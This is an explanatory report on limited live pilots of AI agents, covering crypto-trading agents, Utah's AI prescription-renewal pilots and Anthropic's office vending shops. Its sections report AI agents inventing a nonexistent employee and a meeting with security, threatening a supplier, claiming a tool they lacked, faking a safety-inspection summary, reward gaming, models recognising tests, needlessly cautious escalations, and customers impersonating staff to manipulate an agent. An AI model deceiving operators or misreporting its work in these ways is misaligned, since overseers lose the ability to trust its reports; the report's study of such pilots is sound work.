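# Small live pilots of AI systems with limited authority, and what they can tell policymakers

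## What a bounded live pilot is and what it is meant to show

In an event called DX Terminal Pro, 3,505 AI agents traded cryptocurrency for 21 days with money from members of the public. (An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as ordering, paying or prescribing, rather than only giving answers.) Each agent could trade only 12 tokens, software outside the AI model blocked any trade above a set size, and the owner could pause the agent at any time. *Operating-Layer Controls for Onchain Language-Model Agents Under Real Capital* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) describes how the event worked.

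A bounded live pilot is a time-limited use of an AI system on real people, money or roads, with set limits on its authority and a plan to measure the results. DX Terminal Pro was one example. Companies run such pilots to find out whether a product is ready, and regulators run or license them to decide what to allow next. Article 60 of the EU AI Act governs a close legal counterpart, "testing in real-world conditions", which means temporary testing outside a laboratory or simulated environment to gather reliable data and check that the system meets the law's requirements. The developer first files a plan that sets out the aims, methods, place, people affected and duration. According to the text in the legal archive ETO AGORA, the Act exempts most research and testing before a product's release, but not this kind of testing.

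A bounded live pilot has real consequences but limits how large they can be. A full launch also has real consequences, but it has no planned end and its exposure grows with demand. A laboratory benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, and a wrong answer harms nobody. A simulation adds an environment that responds. In *Trust and Task Completion in the World of Consumer AI Agents* (2026), for example, an AI assistant could browse, buy from, write to and telephone invented restaurants, clinics and airlines, but no run could reach a real person or business.

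### Why anyone tests live

The 2026 International AI Safety Report, by more than a hundred experts, found that evaluations often fail to predict real-world performance, according to the OECD's *A five step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*. One reason is that models can tell when they are being tested. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models transcripts from tests and from real use and asked which was which. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect sorting. This doesn't show whether models recognise tests without being asked, or whether they then behave differently. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites evidence on unprompted recognition from a measurement of a model's internal activity. Signs of test recognition appeared in about 26% of problems from SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of programming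 tasks, and in under 1% of real conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude.

Simulation built from real data predicts how a model will behave after release much better than a fixed test does. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) took real ChatGPT conversations with an older model, cut each one off after a user's message, and had the new model write the next reply. They then compared the rate of misbehaviour in those replies with the rate after release. Among behaviours whose rate changed by at least half, the simulation predicted the direction of the change correctly 92% of the time, compared with 54% for a standard set of difficult prompts.

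The simulation's worst miss was on "calculator hacking", a way of gaming the training reward. It predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher. Williams and colleagues trace their largest errors mainly to differences between the simulated and real environments, such as tools that depend on outside conditions. With a perfect copy of the environment, the largest remaining error would have been about 2.5-fold. An AI agent that orders stock or moves money depends on outside conditions far more than a chatbot does. The method also needs records of earlier real conversations, which may not exist for a new kind of use that has not yet gone live.

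Adversaries are even harder to simulate. A tester can write attacks, but a fraudster studies a system patiently only when there is something to steal. Users also act differently when their own money is at stake. Before DX Terminal Pro, the same team ran a simulation with 36,651 agents and about two million trades. They learned from it about herding among agents and how people steer them, but Barton and colleagues do not count it as evidence of reliable trading, because its currency had no value outside the game.

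The objection to a live test is that it puts people at risk so that others can learn. The objection is strongest when a less risky test could have found the same fault, and it is the reason for the limits described below.

### The parts of a pilot

The first step in a pilot is to decide what the system may do. Bounded authority means that the system may take only listed kinds of action, up to stated amounts, and that this permission can be withdrawn. In DX Terminal Pro, each agent had to choose whether to buy, sell or observe in every cycle. Its access rights let it swap tokens but not withdraw funds or change its own settings. The World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action* (2026), a guide for companies, sorts actions into permitted, conditional and prohibited, and advises starting with work where errors are minor and reversible.

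A cap is a numerical limit on exposure, such as money per action, total budget, number of patients or fleet size. A hard stop is a condition that automatically halts the system and hands the case to a person. The two often work together. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026), on AI agents that run computer networks, treats budgets for time, tool calls and risk as limits at which an agent must automatically stop, escalate or undo its work. Rejecting one bad trade and letting the agent try again a few minutes later is weaker than a hard stop because no person learns of the bad trade.

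Human override is a person's power to block, reverse or halt the system's actions. EU law, as published by the law firm activeMind.legal, requires that overseers have suitable training and authority, and that they can effectively reverse and disregard the system's decisions. Reversal is the hardest part to provide. For example, an owner in DX Terminal Pro could pause an agent or order an emergency sale, but could not undo a settled trade.

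The operator has to plan the measurements before the system takes its first action, or they will be tempted to pick whichever figures came out well. DX Terminal Pro kept a linked record of each owner's instructions, the text the model received, its answer, the result of the software checks and the final trade. An investigator can use a record like this to tell whether a problem came from the owner's instructions or the model's decision.

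A stage gate is a test the system must pass before it gets more authority or more users, and a staged rollout is a series of such steps. The World Economic Forum wants operators to treat every expansion as a change that needs new evidence. Otherwise the system's tasks, users or powers can grow beyond what the trial examined, a problem known as scope creep. An end date also helps prevent this, because without one a pilot can become a launch without anyone deciding that it should. The EU AI Act allows a pilot to run for six months, with one possible extension of six more.

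Many pilots take place inside a regulatory sandbox, a scheme in which a regulator supervises a trial and may relax particular rules while it runs. The OECD's *Why AI Sandboxes matter for responsible innovation and public trust* notes that no definition is universally accepted. Some schemes called sandboxes supply only data and computing facilities. According to *CHAPTER VI*, the law firm Hannes Snellman's copy of the relevant part of the EU's AI Act, a sandbox in the EU is a controlled, time-limited environment under a plan agreed with the authority, and it can include live testing but doesn't have to. Engineers also use "sandbox" for a sealed-off copy of a system where nothing irreversible can happen, which is nearly the opposite of a live pilot.

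### Who checks, and when

The power to override an AI system is of little use unless someone reviews what the system does. A person can approve each action before it takes effect (prior review) or check all or a sample of the actions afterward (retrospective review). As results come in, pilots tend to move from prior review to retrospective review of every action, and then to review of a sample, as Utah's trials of AI prescribing do. With each step, more bad actions can take effect before anyone sees one.

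Suppose reviewers check a random 5% of actions and recognise every bad one they check. If the system breaks and every action goes wrong, they will catch the fault at the 20th bad action on average, with about a one in twenty chance of missing the first 58. If they recognise only half of the bad actions they check, the average rises to 40. Any delay between an action and its check allows more bad actions before the fault is caught.

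Most companies give their AI agents little autonomy. *The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities* (2026) cites a 2025 survey of 306 practitioners by Pan and colleagues, in which 68% of AI agents in production ran for at most ten steps before a person had to step in.

On the top rung, reviewers tire and come to defer to a machine that is usually right. The World Economic Forum warns that approval can become routine when volumes are high, and recommends rotating reviewers and inserting cases with known answers. The decision to move down the ladder is usually based on the agreement rate, the share of cases in which a human reviewer would have decided as the AI did. Deference inflates this rate, at least where reviewers see the AI's answer before forming their own.

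### How much a pilot can lose

Let *c* be the most that one action can lose, *n* the largest number of actions that can take effect before someone intervenes, and *B* the total budget. The loss is a sum of at most *n* amounts, none larger than *c*, and it cannot exceed the budget either. So:

loss ≤ the smaller of *n* × *c* and *B*

If each action can lose at most $50 and the AI can take at most 200 actions, the total loss is at most $10,000. A total budget of $4,000 lowers that maximum to $4,000. These limits hold however the AI behaves, even if it is confused or hostile.

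*n* matters as much as *c*, though designers tend to think about *c*. *n* is the number of actions the system takes per hour multiplied by the hours until someone steps in, so 25 actions an hour over an unwatched eight-hour night makes 200. When many agents run at once, their bounds add up, and agents built on the same model can all fail on the same night.

A limit on each action can do little to reduce losses without a limit on the total. *Insuring Every Action* (2026) simulated a customer-service desk that handles refunds. The mean loss was $302 with no limits and $287 with a fixed cap on each action. A control that charged each action's risk against a small overall reserve cut the mean loss to $13, but much of that saving came from refusing to act. By the paper's measure, the agent kept about a fifth of its full authority under this control, compared with three quarters under the fixed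 cap.

A spending cap holds only if something outside the model enforces it, because the model may not follow an instruction in its prompt to spend no more than $50. DX Terminal Pro had both kinds of control: a "trade size" slider changed the text the model read, while a separate maximum in the software stopped any larger trade from settling. Written limits are easy to mistake for enforced ones. In *Bounded Loops*, a study of spending and completion controls for AI agents, Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) found six cases in their own work where they had declared a limit but nothing enforced it. They also argue for enforcing the cap while a task is running, since a check made only between tasks lets the last one exceed it.

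The bound also does not cover harm to third parties, such as a pedestrian injured by a driverless car, because it counts only money that leaves the operator's account. Even in purely financial pilots, *c* has to be the most an action can lose, which may be far more than its price. For example, an email that costs nothing to send can commit a company to a contract.

Some harm cannot be measured in money. Capping a prescribing system at 100 patients limits how many people it can hurt, but not how badly it can hurt each one. The pilot has to limit that severity by leaving dangerous actions off the list of permitted ones.

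### Three claims that a pilot may support

People cite pilots to argue that the system works, that the safeguards work, or that a rule should change. A pilot can be good evidence for one of these claims and nearly worthless for another.

To show that a system works, a pilot needs to measure outcomes that matter to users and compare them with something, such as human performance on the same cases. Headline figures often measure something narrower. In DX Terminal Pro, 99.9% of submitted transactions settled successfully, but Barton and colleagues explain that this counts only trades that had already passed the software's checks. The figure is good evidence that execution was reliable, but an owner could not use it to judge whether the agent traded well. Prior review also makes results harder to interpret. If doctors correct an AI's mistakes before patients receive anything, good outcomes reflect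 the work of the doctors and the AI together, and a regulator who then removes the doctors is approving an arrangement that nobody has tried. A pilot also needs enough cases for its error rate to be meaningful, and how many is a separate statistical question.

A smooth pilot is weak evidence that the safeguards work, because they may never have been triggered. To test them, someone has to trigger them deliberately. In *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (2026), on AI systems that control physical machines, an approval gate blocked every high-risk request that lacked a person's approval, and every such request went through when the gate was removed. But the approvals were assigned at random, so the experiment tested only the gate, and the paper leaves the quality of human judgement for a later study.

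Planted faults can also mislead once designers have learned them. Bhardwaj and colleagues deliberately damaged pieces of work to test whether automatic checks would detect the damage. They found 47 checks, in code that had already passed review, that would pass work even when the thing they were meant to check was missing. After repairs, none of 209 damaged pieces got through. The researchers then tried a new family of faults without changing the checks, and 23.3% got through.

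A case for changing a rule needs more than either of these. A rule binds every firm, including careless ones that would never have volunteered for a trial, so the evidence has to apply to firms outside the pilot. It also has to show what burdens the existing rule imposes and what harm it prevents, and a pilot that waives the rule for every participant has no comparison group for measuring either. Unless the regulator has said beforehand which result would count against the change, almost any outcome short of a disaster can be taken as support for it. The OECD reports that turning sandbox results into better regulation remains difficult even in Korea, which has run such experiments across many sectors.

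## Utah: AI systems that renew and write prescriptions

In January 2026 Utah announced a limited live pilot, the first of its kind, in which an AI agent renews prescriptions at patients' request. Doctronic, which built the agent, also runs a free medical chatbot and sells video visits with doctors. By October 2026 the state had approved four more medical pilots, including one in which an AI system diagnoses acne and prescribes the first treatment.

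The argument for the pilot starts with how hard it can be to renew a prescription. In *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), Michelle Mello, a professor of health policy and law at Stanford, points out that many patients cannot easily reach or afford a doctor, that doctors are not paid for renewing prescriptions by email, and that many prescriptions for chronic conditions change little over time. She has serious criticisms of the pilot but thinks it should be analyzed rather than dismissed.

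Supporters also cite an estimate that 125,000 Americans die each year because patients don't take their medicine as prescribed. That figure covers every reason for missing a dose. In Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle attributes about 30% of the problem to friction in getting a prescription. His examples include medicine the patient can't afford, a problem that online renewal doesn't address.

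### A promise not to enforce

State and federal laws reserve prescribing for licensed professionals. Utah used a regulatory mitigation agreement for Doctronic instead of rewriting its own prescribing laws. Under the Utah Code, such an agreement lets one participant deploy an AI technology despite a law or rule that might otherwise prevent it. The terms can include reporting duties, safeguards, lower fines and time to fix a violation before any penalty.

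The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which the legislature created in 2024, negotiates these agreements. The agency that regulates the field must also sign, which for prescribing is the state's Division of Professional Licensing. According to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*, an agreement covers one company, one product and one set of tasks for at most 12 months before any extension. The office can end it at any time and for any reason, and the old rule then applies again.

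Utah officials and Doctronic signed their agreement on October 23 and 24, 2025, though it kept the word "draft" in its title. In the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC*, the licensing division promises not to act against Doctronic for unlicensed practice when its AI authorises a renewal. The division also promises not to discipline doctors merely for lending their names to the renewals, as long as they don't deal with the patient directly. The agreement also relaxes some telehealth rules, including a duty to keep medical records and give patients access to them.

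This last promise fits badly with the office's assurance, in its answers to the public, that the licensing standards for the responsible professionals are "untouched". A patient could still sue the named doctor, but the state has given up one of its usual means of making that doctor take care.

Every law that the agreement doesn't name stays in force, including privacy and malpractice law. A state agreement cannot waive federal law. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) oversees AI that directly affects medical decisions, and some experts think Doctronic falls under its authority, according to *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News. Doctronic regards its AI as part of the practice of medicine, which states regulate. Its executives would not tell the reporter whether they had sought the FDA's permission.

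The Utah Legislature's *Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy Amendments* (2026) amended the sandbox law and renumbered several sections, effective May 6. It probably also lengthened the time a pilot can run. Doctronic's agreement, written under the old text, allows one extension of up to 12 months, but the office now says it may grant two, so a pilot could last three years. The amended sections expire on July 1, 2027, so a 12-month pilot that began in October 2026 will outlast them unless the legislature renews them.

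### One renewal, step by step

Doctronic's application, which is part of the agreement, describes the procedure. A patient opens a free account and is told that they are dealing with an AI system and that the state accepts complaints. After the patient acknowledges this, an outside service verifies their identity.

Next, the patient photographs the pill bottle or an old label. Software reads the drug, dose and prescriber from the picture and checks that the name on the label matches the patient's verified identity. If the match fails, the request ends and the patient gets an address for technical support.

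The system then checks Surescripts, a national database of prescriptions, in case the photograph is out of date. If it finds a newer prescription with a different dose or schedule, it hands the case to a doctor with a Utah licence.

If the records agree, the AI asks what the drug is for, whether it is working and whether it has caused side effects. It also asks about other medicines and supplements, allergies, current symptoms, recent changes in health and any laboratory tests that were due. It then compares the answers with clinical guidelines and either recommends a 30-, 60- or 90-day renewal or escalates the case to a doctor. It cannot start a new drug or change a dose. Patients can ask for a human at any point. The pharmacist sees that the renewal came from an AI system and can refer it to a Doctronic doctor.

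The doctor who wrote the original prescription may never learn that it was renewed. Pavelle told Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) that Doctronic leaves it to patients to inform their doctors, although it does send its data to Surescripts, where a doctor's record system can retrieve it.

Gaps in the AI's information are a bigger worry than its reasoning. Surescripts lists what pharmacies dispensed, but not the blood tests, blood pressure readings and new diagnoses found in a full medical record. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) gives the example of a patient on a common type of antidepressant who has since been diagnosed with bipolar disorder. The diagnosis matters for that drug, but the patient may not mention it.

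### The drug list and the three phases

The signed list has 192 drugs in nine classes. It ranges from ibuprofen and vitamins to blood pressure pills, contraceptives, antidepressants and blood thinners. It excludes controlled substances and injections.

In phase one, a doctor approves every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy, for the first 250 patients. In phase two, covering the next 1,000 patients, the renewal goes out first and a doctor reviews every decision afterward. In phase three, doctors check 5 to 10% of renewals each month. (Fierce Healthcare describes phase two as a 10% sample, which would be a much weaker check than the one in the signed text.)

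The protocol lists what Doctronic must measure at each phase, such as how often the AI and the doctors agree, but it doesn't specify what results are needed to pass. The office therefore has to decide what is good enough after seeing the results, while Doctronic waits for the answer. Even 250 renewals without a serious error would be consistent with a serious error rate of around 1%.

Phase three also has no cap on the number of patients. Suppose Doctronic renews 1,000 prescriptions in a month and ten of them are unsafe. A random check of 5% of renewals would have about a 40% chance of including at least one of the ten, and a 10% check would have about a 65% chance. A rare fault could easily go unnoticed for a month or two unless a pharmacist or patient spotted it.

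The first stage gate had a more basic flaw. Renewals of blood pressure pills could have made up most of the 250 prescriptions, and the AI would then have been allowed to renew blood thinners after hardly any testing on them. The office has since changed the rule so that each medication group advances only after 250 prescriptions of its own. If the groups are the nine classes on the signed list, doctors will have to review at least 2,250 prescriptions before the whole list leaves phase one. The least-used groups will stay under prior review the longest. Medical Economics (2026) already described the gate this way in January, so the state may have intended the rule before the contract included it.

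The office also removed two drugs from the list, flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeat, and butalbital, a barbiturate in some headache pills.

### What the first five months showed

In May 2026 the state published results from the first five months, all of them from phase one. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28% to a doctor. The first doctor to review a recommended renewal agreed in 91% of cases and wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, in the other 9%. A second doctor then reviewed those cases. At least one of the two doctors found the renewal appropriate in 97% of all recommended renewals. The reviewing doctors judged 31% of the escalations overly cautious.

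For every 1,000 requests, these percentages work out as follows:

| What the AI did | What the doctors concluded | Requests |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended renewal | First doctor agreed | 655 |
| Recommended renewal | First doctor wanted more information, second found renewal appropriate | 43 |
| Recommended renewal | Neither doctor found renewal appropriate | 22 |
| Escalated | Doctor agreed | 193 |
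| Escalated | Doctor thought it overly cautious | 87 |

Across both kinds of decision, the AI and the first doctor agreed on about 85% of requests. Most of the disagreement came from the AI being too cautious. The 22 renewals that neither doctor supported are more worrying, because in phase two renewals like these would reach the pharmacy before any doctor saw them.

The 97% figure is weaker than it looks because the second doctor saw only the cases in which the first had disagreed with the AI. The second review could therefore raise the AI's score but never lower it. A fair test would also have sent the second doctor some of the renewals that the first had approved. In *Healthcare AI*, the State of Utah's slides for the Medical Licensing Board, officials claim that doctors agree with the AI as often as they agree with each other. They may have data for this, but the published percentages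 can't establish it because they aren't based on two doctors' independent opinions of the same ordinary cases.

All the reviewers were Doctronic's own doctors. They also judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered, so a fact the patient left out would have misled both the doctor and the AI. The agreement rate therefore measures whether a doctor with the same notes would have made the same decision, not how patients fared.

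Neither Fierce Healthcare nor TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* gives the number of cases behind the percentages, though Fierce Healthcare calls the sample small. The state has started an independent evaluation and a third-party check of Doctronic's reported data. The October 2026 version of the office's answers to the public includes no results from either.

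Doctronic's other co-founder, Adam Oskowitz, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can tune the system to approve more renewals. The office said publicly that it was in no hurry for this to happen. If Doctronic loosens the system, the agreement rate from the first five months will apply to an older, more cautious version.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy wrote on its page about the pilot, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, that after about three months neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious incident. Doctronic had analysed the cases in which its doctors disagreed with the AI and rated none above "minor-to-moderate risk". Outside testers who attacked the system to find its weaknesses, known as a red team, found potential vulnerabilities to deliberate misuse. The office concluded that the safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely and that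 hard stops prevent the AI from authorising controlled substances. It said it had no robust evidence of benefits yet because it had scheduled most of those measurements for later phases.

### The Medical Licensing Board asks for a suspension

On April 20, 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's Medical Licensing Board, which advises the state on licensing doctors, asked for the pilot's immediate suspension. In their letter, they complained that the board had learned of the agreement only after the system went live (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026). They argued that each refill requires a fresh judgement about the dose, side effects, interactions and whether the drug still works. They warned that patients who keep refilling without that judgement may stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

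The state refused the next day. In the Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), the heads of the division and the AI office replied that a licensed doctor was reviewing every renewal, so the pilot already met the standard of care. They added that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch, and reminded the Board that its role is advisory. In a footnote, they objected that the Board members had acted outside a public meeting.

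This is a good answer to the claim that patients were in danger that April. It doesn't address the Board's main objection, which is to renewals that no doctor has assessed. Those begin in phase two, when the safeguard the officials cited no longer applies. The officials did say that Doctronic would have to show that it was consistently safe before moving on.

They also invited the Board to review the pilot's data and future proposals, and a joint working group followed. The Board's chair, Alan Smith, speaking for himself, told the Associated Press that officials had essentially told the members they had no say.

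Two weeks after the exchange, the office took up the most specific complaint, that Doctronic doesn't see patients' full medical records. In a May 6 memorandum, it considered requiring access to the record for renewals, with a free video visit as the alternative. The office decided against this, partly because about 22% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider and might lose access. It also noted that pharmacists can already dispense an emergency refill of up to 30 days, or the amount last dispensed, without seeing a full record. It recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records or accept the free visit, and write down the reason when they decline both.

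The office conceded that missing information matters most in the treatment of chronic disease, which is what the pilot covers. It argued that the risk was modest because the drug list already left out medicines that need routine laboratory monitoring. That argument seems inconsistent with the same memorandum, in which the office proposed requiring a blood test on file for patients on chlorthalidone, a blood pressure drug, and current laboratory values for patients on three drugs that prevent blood clots.

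For those three drugs, apixaban, rivaroxaban and clopidogrel, the office also proposed a fixed set of questions about bleeding, new medicines and planned surgery. Any "yes" would send the case to a doctor. The first refill would last only 30 days, and the patient would have to see a doctor at about day 90. Members of the medical and pharmacy boards had publicly raised concerns about these drugs, so their criticism changed the safeguards even though the state rejected the suspension.

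In June the American College of Physicians (2026), which has 163,000 members, wrote to the Board, urging it to press for strong safeguards and continued oversight by doctors.

### Who pays for a mistake, and how far the tasks can spread

Mello's main legal criticism, according to TechTarget, is that the contract leaves it unclear how far Doctronic is accountable if its AI injures a patient. The state answers that patients keep every legal remedy they had before, but that helps only if the law already gives them a good claim against the company. In Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*, Mello says the courts have not settled whether it does, mostly because nobody has asked them to decide.

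The office found a clause in Doctronic's terms of service stating that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice", along with a denial that any doctor-patient relationship existed and a limit on damages of $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The company had tried to exclude malpractice liability while the state was assuring the public that malpractice law still applied. In its May memorandum, the office called for Doctronic to remove the malpractice clause entirely and stop applying the other two to AI renewals.

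The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy applied the lesson in later contracts. Its *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) with the acne company Nolla Health forbids user terms that limit liability for harm from the AI's outputs and requires Nolla to submit its terms for review before launch. The office also now says participants must insure themselves against harm from AI or set aside their own money to cover it. Doctronic's original agreement has no such clause, although the company says it holds a malpractice policy for its AI.

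Mello also warns about scope creep. She notes that once an organisation has accepted an AI system, the vendor may be able to change it significantly without facing the same scrutiny again. She considers most of the drugs on Doctronic's list low-risk, so she is mainly concerned about later changes. Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare that once the system has proved safe, he hopes to add diabetes drugs and GLP-1 drugs, a group that includes popular weight-loss injections. The state's slides for the Board mention about 40 new proposals for pilots.

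In the state's defence, each new company has needed a separate agreement with its own limits. Officials also seem to take Mello's views seriously, since she sits on their healthcare advisory group. The risk of a vendor quietly adding features is greater within an existing agreement. The office's director can amend Doctronic's protocol in writing after consulting the licensing division, and the contract does not require new test results first.

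### Psychiatric refills, acne and physical therapy

Legion Health's pilot covers refills for stable patients on psychiatric drugs, such as common treatments for anxiety and depression. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, the system may not handle controlled substances, benzodiazepines or antipsychotics. It must stop if it finds signs of suicidal thoughts, mania, severe side effects or pregnancy, and the pilot began with doctors reviewing the first 250 requests. August AI runs another refill pilot. Expect Fitness is allowed to offer assessments, symptom screening and conservative physical therapy exercises. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) reports that two of the state's health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, had also joined by October 9.

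Nolla Health's pilot goes further than the refill pilots because no doctor has made a diagnosis beforehand. Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, reports that its AI assesses a patient's acne and prescribes treatment, at prices starting at $4.99 a month. The AI can choose only from a short list of creams and other topical treatments, so it cannot prescribe pills such as isotretinoin (Accutane), a powerful acne drug. Hard stops block or escalate cases in which the patient is under 18, pregnant or breastfeeding, or has severe acne or a known medical reason to avoid the treatment. Some of these stops presumably depend on the patient answering truthfully.

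The office wrote tighter conditions for Nolla than it had for Doctronic a year earlier:

| | Doctronic | Nolla Health |
|---|---|---|
| Prior review | One doctor approves each renewal | Two independent doctors approve each prescription |
| Condition for ending it | 250 prescriptions in each medication group and the office's approval, with no pass mark in the signed protocol | At least 95% agreement and no missed hard stops over hundreds of cases |
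| Retrospective review | Every decision for the next 1,000 patients | Weekly |
| Long-term sample | 5 to 10% a month | At least 10% a month, plus every reported adverse event or disagreement |
| After a serious failure | The office can demand a plan or end the agreement | Automatic pause and return to full prior review |

Bruce gives smaller numbers for Nolla's stages, with prior review for the first 100 patients and retrospective review up to the 500th.

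The automatic return is probably the most useful addition. Nolla must report any critical system failure, data breach or severe adverse event within 24 hours, and the AI then loses its independence until further notice. With Doctronic, an official would have to decide that something was wrong and then what to do about it.

How strict the 95% threshold is depends on how the office defines agreement. Doctronic's results would fail if the office counted only the first doctor's opinion (91%) and pass if support from either doctor were enough (97%). Two doctors review each Nolla case, so the same question will come up whenever they disagree. The office's public description of the pilot doesn't make clear how those cases will be counted.

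### Doctronic after October 2026

Doctronic's 12 months ended in late October 2026. In its answers to the public that month, the office said that renewal wasn't automatic and that any continuation was still to be decided. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026), a blog post of December 1, describes the pilot as still operating under an agreement, which suggests that the state extended it. It is less clear whether the pilot has left phase one. In July, Doctronic told the Associated Press that it expected to move to fully automated refills soon. In its October answers, the office explains the new gate for each medication group but doesn't report that any group has passed it.

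The office must report to the legislature before November 30 each year on its findings, its agreements and any laws it recommends. On November 24 it also published draft legislation on clinical AI for the 2027 session, which it describes as open to change. The draft partly answers Mello's question about liability. Nonalgorithmic explains that anyone who controls an AI system that acts before a clinician reviews its output, including the developer, would count as a health care provider, and patients could sue them for malpractice. No mitigation agreement could waive that liability.

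The draft also defines "meaningful review" by a clinician. Checking only a sample of outputs would not count, nor would checking an output after it reaches the patient. Doctronic's second and third phases rely on these kinds of review, which the draft would allow only inside the sandbox. A system that passed every gate would therefore still need a temporary agreement to keep running.

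## Anthropic's office shops: an AI with a small budget

In 2025, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had an AI agent run a small shop in its San Francisco office. Anthropic ran the experiment, called Project Vend, with Andon Labs, a startup that had already built Vending-Bench, a simulation in which an AI model manages a vending machine. A company can test such a shop on its own staff without the state permission that Utah's AI systems need, because a bad prescription can injure a patient, while a badly run snack shop mostly loses its owner's money.

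### The first shop

The shop was a small refrigerator with some baskets on top and an iPad for self-checkout. The agent, which staff nicknamed Claudius, ran on Claude Sonnet 3.7. Its job was to run the shop profitably, which meant keeping it stocked, setting prices and avoiding bankruptcy. Anthropic also told Claudius it could sell more unusual things than office snacks. The agent could search the web, change prices at the checkout, talk to customers on the messaging platform Slack, and keep notes. It needed the notes because the shop's full history was too long for the model to read at once.

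Claudius had less independence than this suggests. Its email tool couldn't reach the outside world. When it wrote to a wholesaler, the message went to Andon Labs, whose staff acted as the wholesaler without telling Claudius. They also restocked the fridge.

The shop lost money. Its value fell most steeply after an employee jokingly asked for a tungsten cube and others joined in. Claudius bought a large batch of metal cubes and sold them for less than it had paid, because it quoted prices without checking costs. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of the soft drink Irn-Bru, which cost $15 online, Claudius only promised to keep the request in mind. For a time it told customers to send payments to an account it had made up. Customers also talked it into discounts and free goods. After one of them pointed out that nearly everyone getting the 25% employee discount was an employee, Claudius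 announced an end to discount codes, then brought them back within days.

It did better at finding suppliers for unusual requests, and it refused orders for sensitive items and requests for dangerous instructions.

On March 31, 2025, Claudius described a conversation with Sarah, a nonexistent employee of Andon Labs. When a real employee pointed this out, Claudius threatened to find another restocking service and claimed to have signed its contract in person at the address of the Simpsons, the cartoon family. The next morning it told customers that it would deliver their orders itself, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. When staff replied that it had no body, it tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security team. It then wrote in its notes that security had explained the episode as an April Fool's joke, at a meeting that never took place, and returned to normal. Anthropic doesn't know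 what triggered the episode or why it ended, so it couldn't say how to prevent another.

Anthropic blamed most of the ordinary mistakes on poor tools and instructions, and on the model's training as a helpful assistant, which made it agree to requests too readily. The company expected better tools and models to fix many of these mistakes.

### Seven machines and $50,000 of store credit

By August 2025 Andon Labs had seven vending machines in the offices of AI companies and similar firms. Its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) reports total sales of more than $14,000 to over 500 users, across six models. No agent had made a meaningful profit, even though staff regularly stepped in to help.

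In one case, an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4 announced a "happy hour" and sold $50 of store credit for $1. A customer asked for a thousand of these credits, worth $50,000, and the agent let him pay the $1,000 bill with the credit he was buying. It also agreed to sell a Tesla Cybertruck for $1. After someone questioned the finances, the agent asked Andon Labs for guidance and cancelled the orders. A spending cap would not have helped, because the agent had made promises without spending any money.

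Having a person review the agents' actions beforehand did help. The agents saw only the names of Slack users, so some customers copied an Andon Labs employee's profile and got an agent to agree to sell MacBooks for $5 each. No order went out, because a person had to complete every purchase. Human review also stopped an email asking MIT to license its algorithms to the vending business. Because customers were trying to get bad orders through, this was a real test of the safeguard.

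The agents also invented things to please people. One, running on OpenAI's GPT-5, described in detail a tool for filling Amazon shopping carts that it did not have, and kept claiming to have it when an employee challenged it. Another produced a summary of a safety inspection that had never happened, with a link to the supposed document. An operator who relied on the agent's reports would have believed the machine had passed. Andon Labs used other AI models to monitor the agents' messages, but these models were given only short stretches of the messages at a time and often couldn't determine whether a statement was true.

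### A second phase with an AI chief executive

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes the second phase, in which the company changed the model and most of its setup. Claudius ran on Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5. It got a system for keeping customer records, a browser for comparing suppliers, and a stock list that always showed what each item had cost. It could also create payment links to collect payment before ordering. Anthropic still gave it no way to pay for anything, so that a person would check every purchase.

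The agent also got two AI colleagues. Clothius made T-shirts, hats and other branded goods. Seymour Cash, the "chief executive", set sales targets and approved financial decisions. The business grew to two machines in San Francisco and one site each in New York and London.

Weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared as the phase went on, though Anthropic joked that the shop still couldn't reliably make a profit on its most popular items. Its account charts the profits but gives no total. In one message, Seymour Cash reported revenue so far of $2,649.20 against a quarterly target of $15,000, but miscalculated the remaining gap by about $64.

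The chief executive, Seymour Cash, may have made things worse. After it arrived, discounts fell by about 80% and free items by half, but it tripled refunds and doubled store credits, which give up all the revenue from a sale. It approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. Some nights it and Claudius messaged each other until morning about "eternal transcendence". The two agents ran on the same underlying model and shared many weaknesses, which is a reason to doubt any safeguard in which one copy of a model supervises another.

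Anthropic says that requiring Claudius to follow set procedures was one of the changes that helped most. Before quoting a price or delivery date for a new product, Claudius had to check both with its research tools. Prices rose and quoted delivery times got longer, but both became more realistic. Anthropic also credits better prompts and Clothius's clearly separate role, and it admits that customers had grown tired of haggling.

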